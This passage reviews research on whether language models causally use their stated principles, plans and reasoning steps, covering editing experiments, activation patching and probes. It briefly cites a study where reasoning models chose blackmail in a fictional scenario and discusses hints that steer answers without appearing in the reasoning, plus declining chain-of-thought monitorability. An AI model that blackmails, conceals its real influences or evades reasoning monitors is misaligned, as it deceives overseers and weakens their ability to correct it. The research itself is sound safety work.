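Replacing the principle with a placebo of the same length can isolate the effect of its content, but deleting it can't, because deletion also shortens the prompt and gives the model less computation before it answers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists similar edits to chains of thought, including cutting them short, adding a mistake and substituting meaningless symbols. It also points out that these tests can't be checked against a definitive measure, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning.

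A model may also write the deleted text again later. With PV = nRT deleted, PaLM-2L could easily restate the law mid-solution. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Thought Branches* by repeatedly regenerating the reasoning until the deleted idea no longer appeared. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

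When researchers inserted a new idea into a model's reasoning, such as doubt about the blackmail, handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects. A model may therefore seem not to depend on its reasoning only because the researcher's edit doesn't fit the surrounding text.

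### A preplan from the wrong problem

Wang and Zhang ran the closest published test of an abstraction-first method. They took the four models they had trained to write preplans, replaced the preplans for the MATH-500 problems, and let the models write their own plans and solutions as usual. The table shows majority-vote accuracy over sixteen solutions.

| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
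|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
| Own, with sentences shuffled | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Content-free | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| From another problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

The models scored 22 to 52 points lower with a preplan from another problem than with a content-free placebo. Wang and Zhang conclude that the models use their preplans, since an ignored preplan could not have misled them. This is good evidence that a preplan's content can affect the answer. But the models' own preplans beat the placebo by only 2.2 to 6.4 points. Averaged over the four models, the benefit was 4 points, compared with a harm of 43 points.

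The asymmetry makes sense because the question is still in the prompt. A capable model can work out much of a correct preplan from the question, so supplying one adds little. A preplan for a different problem conflicts with the question, and the model may follow the preplan instead. We therefore can't estimate the benefit of a correct preplan from the damage a wrong one does.

Even the small benefit is hard to interpret, because the placebo may not be neutral for models trained on informative preplans. With the placebo, Qwen3-4B scored 94.2%, below the 96.0% it scored before any of this training. Some of the 3-point advantage of its own preplan may therefore come from the placebo disrupting the model.

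Wang and Zhang take the shuffled preplans as evidence that the models rely on the information and not its order. That fits Qwen3-4B, which lost only 0.8 points. But Llama3.1-8B lost 8 points, or 40 problems, which is about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. It also scored 1.6 points lower than with the placebo, though that gap is only eight problems and could be chance. For this model, shuffling the sentences removed all their benefit. The three Qwen models together kept a little over half of their advantage over the placebo.

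The results also don't show how the wrong preplans misled the models. A model might have tried to solve the other problem, applied an unsuitable method to the right one, or become confused. Qwen3-4B still solved 79.2% of the problems in at least one of sixteen attempts, so it could often recover. A more informative edit would keep the preplan on the right problem but change one piece of advice. For the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, researchers could replace the advice to factor with advice to use the discriminant, then check whether the model repeats the earlier wrong count of 84.

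These models were also rewarded during training for making their plans follow their preplans, so following an irrelevant preplan is close to what they were trained to do. A model given only a prompt, without this training, might ignore such a preplan, so the results don't carry over to prompting.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in agents that fix software: they did worse with a bad, incomplete plan than with no plan. Removing a step sometimes helped, though. When the plan no longer included writing a test to reproduce the bug, some agents fixed bugs they had previously failed to fix, mainly because they had been unable to write a good test.

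### Editing rubrics, checklists and program traces

It is often unclear what answer an edit to a preplan should lead to. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In RiceChem, for example, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false. The grade is the weighted total of these items, so changing one from true to false determines what the new grade should be.

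The other three tasks work similarly. In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no subquestions about a claim before giving a verdict on it. In TabFact, it writes a database query to check a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python program line by line before predicting the output. The researchers changed a subanswer, part of the query, or a variable's value, then asked the model for a new final answer. They introduced an error if the model's intermediate text was correct and corrected it if it was wrong.

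The experiment covered 12 models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-235B, with built-in reasoning switched off. The table shows the percentage of final answers that matched the intermediate text, averaged over the models.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63.3 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| AVeriTeC | 69.8 | 54.6 | 45.6 |
| TabFact | 29.2 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| CRUXEval | 46.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 |

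Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between how often a model matches before the edit and how often it matches both before and after, which is 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. This gap overstates the effect of the edits. It can't be negative, and some gap would appear even if the edits made no difference, because the model has a second chance to make a mistake. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B matched its rubric 83% of the time both before and after the edit, but the gap was still 13 points.

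Comparing the rates before and after the change is fairer. Agreement fell by 6 points on RiceChem, 15 on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, and rose by 19 on TabFact. It was already low on most tasks before the change, so the models often failed to follow even their own intermediate text.

The largest drop was on CRUXEval, where Qwen3-235B went from 74% to 17% while the smallest Qwen model stayed at 26%. A strong model can work out the output from the program, which is still in the prompt, and ignore the edited trace. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up the rubric, the larger models mostly followed the edits. So a model seems more likely to use intermediate text when it can't easily reach the answer without it.

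Most models also followed an edit more often when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. This resembles the asymmetry with preplans, but the researchers could correct the intermediate text only where the model had got it wrong. Those cases were probably harder, which may explain some of the difference.

When the model passed its intermediate text to a software tool that computed the answer, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that many of the original failures came from difficulty with the computation. But the tool also never receives the question, so the model can no longer take a shortcut from the question to the answer and only has to copy the edited text correctly. Someone who wants an answer to depend on an editable checklist would do better to have software calculate it than to ask the model to follow the checklist.

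Stronger instructions did not reliably make answers follow the edited text. Telling Qwen-3 8B that the edited text took priority over everything else raised its rate of matching both times from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training it to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the RiceChem rate to 73% but left the AVeriTeC rate at 29%, close to the original 31%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) likewise found that asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary hardly made its answers more dependent on the steps. The share of necessary steps was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the standard prompt.

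### Planting errors in a reasoning model's draft

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the drafts that six reasoning models wrote before answering. They used 198 GPQA questions and 88 factual questions from MMLU. One kind of error relabelled the multiple-choice options, so that A became B, B became C, and so on. A model that accepted the relabelling should have moved its answer along by one letter. The other kind added a mistake to the option the model had chosen, which should have led it to choose a different one.

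The researchers counted a response as faithful if the model either followed the error and changed its conclusion to match, or explicitly rejected the error and kept its conclusion. The models met this standard in 46% to 58% of cases on GPQA and 49% to 68% on MMLU. Because rejecting the error also counts as faithful, these rates don't measure how often the draft changed the answer.

How the error was introduced made a considerable difference. Averaged over the six models, the rate for relabelled options on GPQA was 38% when the error appeared as an ordinary next step and 57% when it appeared as a second look at earlier reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model can continue its existing reasoning past an ordinary step, while a second look prompts it to re-evaluate. A stated principle's influence might also depend on how the prompt presents it, whatever its content.

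In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the draft. They either asserted a different answer without support or added a plausible argument for one. The table shows the percentage of final answers that matched the new conclusion.

| Model | GPQA, asserted | GPQA, argued | MMLU, asserted | MMLU, argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 23.1 | 19.7 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
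| R1-8B | 41.5 | 27.2 | 75.3 | 29.9 |
| R1-14B | 24.3 | 54.3 | 59.0 | 73.6 |
| R1-32B | 17.4 | 42.8 | 74.1 | 90.3 |
| QwQ | 17.3 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| OR1 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 41.9 | 58.7 |

The four R1 models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while QwQ and OR1 were trained with reinforcement learning. OR1 started from R1-32B, so those two models are the best comparison. OR1 followed the altered conclusions less often than R1-32B in every column. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a model's answer less dependent on what its draft states, but this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

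Models with low rates may still have used their drafts. If ten paragraphs support option B and a last sentence asserts C without a reason, choosing B may be the better use of the draft. The larger models followed a conclusion more often when the draft gave reasons for it, which suggests some sensitivity to those reasons.

The models also did new reasoning after the draft. When the researchers made R1-7B answer immediately, it matched the asserted conclusion on 76.8% of GPQA questions, compared with 23.1% when it could explain its answer first. A stated principle comes before the whole solution, so the model has more opportunity to depart from it than from a draft's conclusion.

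### The effect of testing only correct answers

Researchers sometimes run these tests only on questions that the model originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can bias the result. Let C be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responded to the edit as it should have. The average response over all questions is E[A], and the average over correctly answered ones is E[AC]/E[C]. The difference is

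E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive if the model tends to respond properly on the questions it gets right, as it might on easy ones. In that case, keeping only correct answers makes the model seem more dependent on its reasoning than it is.

Pan and Pan measured this on arithmetic tasks by changing an intermediate value and checking whether the model reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 original tasks correctly. It responded properly to the change on 50.7% of all tasks and on 58.1% of those it had originally got right. The overlap was 0.515 × 0.581 ≈ 0.299, so the formula gives

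(0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 percentage points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, of which only the last was significant by itself. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. The researchers edited values in the task and not text that the model had written, so the size of the bias could differ for stated principles. The formula applies to both.

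Testing step-back prompting only on problems the model answered correctly could exclude the most revealing cases. Such a test would have left out the tennis ball and helium balloon problems, where PaLM-2L did not follow the principles it had stated.

### Rejecting a formula and using it anyway

The closest evidence about stated principles in science comes from *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote pairs of environmental science problems covering 72 physical mechanisms. A standard formula works for one problem in each pair but fails for the other because one condition has changed. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the increase in its concentration when that increase is small. For a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct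 logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

When asked whether the standard formula was valid, DeepSeek V4 Flash said no for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it worked, so it could sometimes tell when the formula was invalid. But this judgement seemed to make no difference to what it did next. When it answered incorrectly, its answer matched the invalid formula's result 53% of the time if it had rejected the formula and 52% if it had accepted it.

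This comparison has its own selection problem, because it includes only wrong answers. If rejecting the formula had helped the model solve some problems, those successes would be missing. In a more direct test, Ran and colleagues told the model that it had judged the formula invalid and asked it to solve the problem accordingly. The effect was small at best, raising accuracy on the problems concerned by 2.5 points (95% interval −1.9 to 8.4) compared with only asking the model to solve them.

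Asking models to recall relevant formulas first, much as step-back prompting does, raised accuracy on the problems outside the standard formula's range by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The 1.4-point gain could be chance. Supplying the right formula helped much more. On 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23% without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right one.

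A correct principle can evidently help a great deal when it contains something the model would not otherwise have used. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, the models wrote their own preplans, which may be why the preplans helped so little. These results are for models with reasoning switched off. Frontier models with reasoning switched on scored 97% to 99% on a related set of problems.

### The missing experiment

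Nobody appears to have published a test that changes the principle in a step-back prompt or the plan in a plan-and-solve prompt. The step-back test would be easy to run. A researcher could save the principles from the first call, edit them, and include them in the second call with the original question.

Each question would need five versions of the second prompt: one with the model's own principle, one with a paraphrase of it, one with a placebo of the same length, one with a principle from another question, and one with a false version of the right law. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares agents with and without written plans, recommends similar controls, including shuffled plans. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) provides prompts for generating plausible but wrong steps and paraphrases that keep every detail.

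The false law is the most useful edit because it predicts a particular wrong answer. Suppose the prompt stated the gas law as PV = nRT². Doubling the temperature and multiplying the volume by eight would then give

nR(2T)² / 8V = (4/8) · nRT²/V = P/2

An answer of P/2 would be strong evidence that the model used the written law, while P/4 would suggest that it relied on what it already knew. The answer predicted from the changed law must not also be a common mistake. In the astronaut problem, for example, changing g = Gm/r² to g = Gm/r would make the predicted weight 800 N, which PaLM-2L gave even with the correct law.

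A model that rejects a false textbook law might still use a true one, so the experiment should also include laws that models don't reliably recall. A correct statement of one of these laws should raise accuracy well above the placebo level, as it did in the environmental science problems.

With plan-and-solve prompting, the researcher would have to stop the model after the plan, change the plan, and let the model continue. A model that follows the mistaken plan for the dance class should answer 55%, and one that returns to the question should answer 60%.

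The test would need about 2,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. This assumes that swapping a principle for a placebo changes whether the model is right about as often as step-back prompting did for PaLM-2L, which was on 49 of 151 physics questions. Measuring log-probabilities could reduce the number of questions needed, since they also show when an edit makes an answer less likely without changing it.

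## Does the model's internal computation use what it wrote?

Editing a stated principle shows how a model responds to the edited text, but doesn't necessarily show how it used the original. A model whose transcript is edited to contain a false gas law may apply that law, even if it would have calculated the pressure without relying on the original statement. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have got the same information from internal computation that the edit didn't affect.

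Researchers can study a model's internal computation more directly by working with the numbers it produces as it reads and writes. At every token, each layer of a transformer adds to the values in a list of numbers called the residual stream. The values at a particular token and layer are called activations, and the model uses the activations of earlier tokens to compute those of later ones.

### Swapping one internal state for another

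Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used it on chains of lookups among invented names, which a model can't have memorised. Suppose the prompt contains three facts: the dax of Morvin is Pelka, the zib of Pelka is Truvo, and the zib of Sarn is Holbet. The model must find the zib of the dax of Morvin. The test then goes as follows:

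1. In the clean run, the model writes "Pelka" as step 1 and "Truvo" as step 2, and answers Truvo.
2. In the counterfactual run, the prompt makes Sarn the dax of Morvin. The model writes "Sarn", then "Holbet", and answers Holbet.
3. The researchers save the activations at one layer for the tokens where the model wrote "Sarn".
4. They rerun the clean prompt up to the end of step 1, putting the saved activations in place of those for "Pelka".
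5. The model continues from there. If it answers Holbet, the content of step 1 reached the answer.

The transcript still has "Pelka" as step 1, and the prompt still gives Pelka as the dax of Morvin. Because the fact about Sarn is in both prompts, the researchers know which wrong answer to expect. A patch that only disrupted the model's computation would be unlikely to produce that name.

The test set had 250 chains of two to six steps. Qwen3-4B answered 224 of them correctly in the required format, and the researchers patched those. At layer 8 of 36, the patch produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 cases. Patching the same activations into a random position did so in 11.3%. As expected, patches made after the model had answered never changed the answer.

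Patching the fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted in 83% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat this rate as the ceiling and report that patching the stated steps reached about 96% of it, though the printed figures give 76.9 / 83 ≈ 93%. The effect of patching a step disappeared by layer 20, which suggests that the model reads its earlier steps from the shallow and middle layers.

The model may simply be copying in some of these successes. The 250 chains contain 1,000 steps, but only 750 if the last step of each chain is excluded, so the 851 cases must include some last steps. By then the model has already written the final answer and only has to repeat it.

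### The gap between the two tests

The researchers also edited the text of the same steps, replacing "Pelka" with "Sarn" and letting the model continue. It gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Where both tests covered the same step, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step chains and 6.6 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model depends on its reasoning, especially on easy problems.

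That may be right, but the patch could also understate how much the model relies on its written steps. A text edit replaces the word at every layer. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where the model can still read it when it writes the next step, so some gap would appear even in a model that relied on its steps completely. Patching also only partly answers the original objection to text editing. It removes the visible contradiction between the transcript and the prompt, but it still gives the model altered content, which the model might follow even if it could have reached the answer another way.

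The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the patch in 54.8% of cases. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The mix of steps may explain part of the fall, since the last step is half of a two-step chain but a sixth of a six-step chain.

Both models are small and from the same family, the tasks were synthetic lookups, and each patch changed a specific intermediate result. Nobody seems to have patched a general principle in this way.

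### Harder problems, more dependence or less?

Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that models depended more on their written steps when problems were harder, the opposite of Qwen3-1.7B's pattern. They took solutions that had led to correct answers, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with Gemma's ordinary accuracy as a guide to difficulty.

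| Test | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the errors in GSM8K were changed numbers and operations, while those in the other two were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tested changed numbers on a hard arithmetic task from BBH, and Gemma followed 64.5% of them. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

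The BBH figure is probably too high. In a random sample of BBH replies, the rate was 44% according to the published labels but 24% according to two human annotators. The annotators' rate for BBH was still higher than their rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (zero).

The R1 model rarely followed errors on any of the tests. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the model learned by imitation, so any such effect would have to be indirect, through what it imitated.

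A low rate on easy problems shows that the model didn't need the altered step to be correct. It doesn't prove that the original steps were unused, since a model that encounters a wrong number can go back to the question for the right one. In some replies the model does this explicitly, writing, for example, "wait, the problem says 3, not 7".

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found a similar trend without editing anything. They had the model restart 50 times from each point in its own solution to see how each new step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. They call a step consequential if it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly every response from the Qwen3 models had at least one such step on AIME problems, but fewer did on GSM8K and MATH-500.

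The lookup experiment and Jia and Mu's experiment disagree less than they seem to, because "harder" means something different in each. In the lookup experiment, harder problems have more steps, but each step is as simple as before. The names are invented, so a model can't recall the answer at any chain length, and a model that can do the steps should rely on them about equally at every length. Qwen3-4B's flat results fit this explanation. In Jia and Mu's experiment, harder problems are ones the model often gets wrong, and a model near the limit of its ability is less able to detect or correct a bad step.

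The scoring rule can also affect the results. Jia and Mu count an error as followed whenever the final answer is wrong. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane require one particular name, so after a patch to step 1 of a six-step chain, the model has to get five more lookups right, and a weak model will sometimes fail. The text-editing test has the same requirement, and Qwen3-1.7B scored below 50% on six-step chains there too.

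Written steps therefore seem to matter most when a model has no easier way to reach the answer but can still use what it has written. This is an interpretation of three quite different experiments, but it also fits the earlier finding that Qwen3-235B mostly ignored edited traces of short Python programs, whose output it could work out from the code.

### Steps that look important

A reader can't easily tell which steps matter. Du and colleagues describe a model that twice stopped to check for a mistake while solving a geometry problem, using almost the same words each time. The first check didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

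They measure a step's importance by its advantage,

A = Q − V

where V is the chance of reaching the final answer before the step and Q the chance once the model has written it. For the two checks, A is 0 and 0.42. Only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential on the main test problems with its thinking mode off.

Language models asked to pick out those steps from the text did poorly. Training helped, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions and only 8% to 16% in correct ones. Choosing steps with a second set of restarts would have given rates of about 62% and 72%, respectively. Wrong solutions may be easier partly because many of them go wrong at the step where the model announces its answer, which is easy to spot.

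A stated principle can have low advantage and still be useful. Suppose a model writes PV = nRT for every gas problem and always uses it. The chance of a right answer before it writes the law already reflects its use, so writing it doesn't change that chance and A is zero. Patching the same text could still change the answer. Advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of a right answer, while patching tests whether information travels from one place to another, and a routine principle may carry a lot of information without changing that chance.

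### Is the answer settled before the reasoning?

If a model has chosen its answer before it writes a principle, the principle can only justify that choice. Researchers can look for early choices with a probe, a small program trained to predict something about the model from its activations.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to see when the hint changed the model's answer. The researchers kept only the cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then trained probes on the activations from just before the model wrote its first token of reasoning.

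The probes predicted whether the hint would change the answer with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random case where the hint changed the answer higher than a random case where it didn't, so guessing would give 50%. The probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which could read the full reasoning, at telling hint-driven answers from ones that merely agreed with the hint.

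Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to identify the hinted option itself from the activations. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a probe at layer 20 identified it 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but its accuracy was barely above chance in the middle. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, although it never writes that it does so.

This is good evidence that a model can lean towards an answer before it gives any reasons, and that its reasons can leave out what influenced it, but weaker evidence that the answer is already settled at that point. A model is presumably more open to a hint when it doesn't know the answer, and the probe may be detecting that uncertainty. The hinted option was also readable at the end even when the model had rejected it.

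Being able to read information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, either. Jia and Mu trained probes that could tell fairly well whether Gemma would follow an error, then pushed its activations in the directions the probes had found. Pushing in a single direction had almost no effect. The strongest push along eight directions at once rescued 14 of 57 solutions that would otherwise have followed the error.

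Du and colleagues report a result that resembles early commitment in ordinary mathematics. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the very first step, up from 24% without it. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But they measured this by letting the model write out full solutions, and a model can reliably reach the right answer that way without having it before it starts writing. Wrong answers were rarely fixed at the start, with about 12% fixed in thinking mode and 1% to 3% without it.

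### From a step to a principle

A stated principle is further from the answer than any of the steps in these experiments. The model can look up the next fact from "Pelka" alone, but it must combine PV = nRT with a doubled temperature and an eightfold volume before the law gives a result. The law may influence the answer only through the working, and this can fail if the law doesn't shape the working or if the working doesn't shape the answer. If changing a law changed the working in half of all solutions, and the changed working changed the answer in 77% of those, the law would change the answer in only about 38% of solutions (0.5 × 0.77). Both failures occurred in PaLM-2L's physics solutions, the first with the falling tennis ball and the second with the astronaut.

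Early text does have more influence than later text. In Jia and Mu's experiments, models followed errors placed a quarter of the way through a solution 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. This is partly because an early error has more steps left to affect. In step-back prompting, the principle comes before all the steps.

Textbook laws also differ from invented names because a model could still recall the real law after a patch, so the 76.9% for lookups is probably too high for familiar physics. It may be more accurate for a specialised formula that the model seldom recalls unaided.

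Patching could test this with the false law PV = nRT², which gives P/2 as the answer to the gas question instead of P/4. A researcher would save the activations for the false law in one run and substitute them for those of the true law in another. The researcher could do this twice, once letting the model write new steps and once keeping the original steps fixed. If the answer P/2 appeared only with new steps, the law would be acting through the steps. If it appeared even with the original steps, the model would be using the law in a way its text doesn't show.

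A law takes several tokens and the false version takes more, so the two sets of activations don't line up neatly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had the same trouble with names of different lengths, even after limiting each name to three tokens. For many principles, it is also impossible to predict which wrong answer the false version should produce. For example, no one could say in advance what number should follow from replacing "energy is conserved" with "momentum is conserved".

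### Reasoning that never reaches the page

All of this assumes that the model needs to write something. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their pretraining goes further, as measured by perplexity. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability.

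Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from e^(−0.99) ≈ 37% for GPT-3.5 to e^(−0.76) ≈ 47% for the recent model.

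It isn't surprising that lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning. Ordinary text often gives a result without the intermediate steps, and a model has to do some of those steps internally to predict the result well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. The correlation could have other causes, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and differ in other ways.

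Architecture may be one of those ways. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have shown that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks with no written reasoning. The model could simply be more capable, or it could be a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. OpenAI has reportedly used such a design, though the paper treats this as speculation. Looping would loosen the limit described earlier on how much a transformer can compute before it must write something down.

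Writing the gas law first could plausibly make the difference for PaLM-2L, which got the question wrong when it answered directly. A model that can answer correctly without writing anything doesn't need the law it states. It may still use the law once it has written it, but a correct law followed by a correct answer doesn't show that it did. Asking the same question with no room for reasoning is a simple way to check how much the text could have contributed, but it doesn't identify which parts the model used.

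Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. They call both of their measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, but they expect better models to be harder to monitor this way. A better model will probably state the right principle more often, but the statement will be weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.
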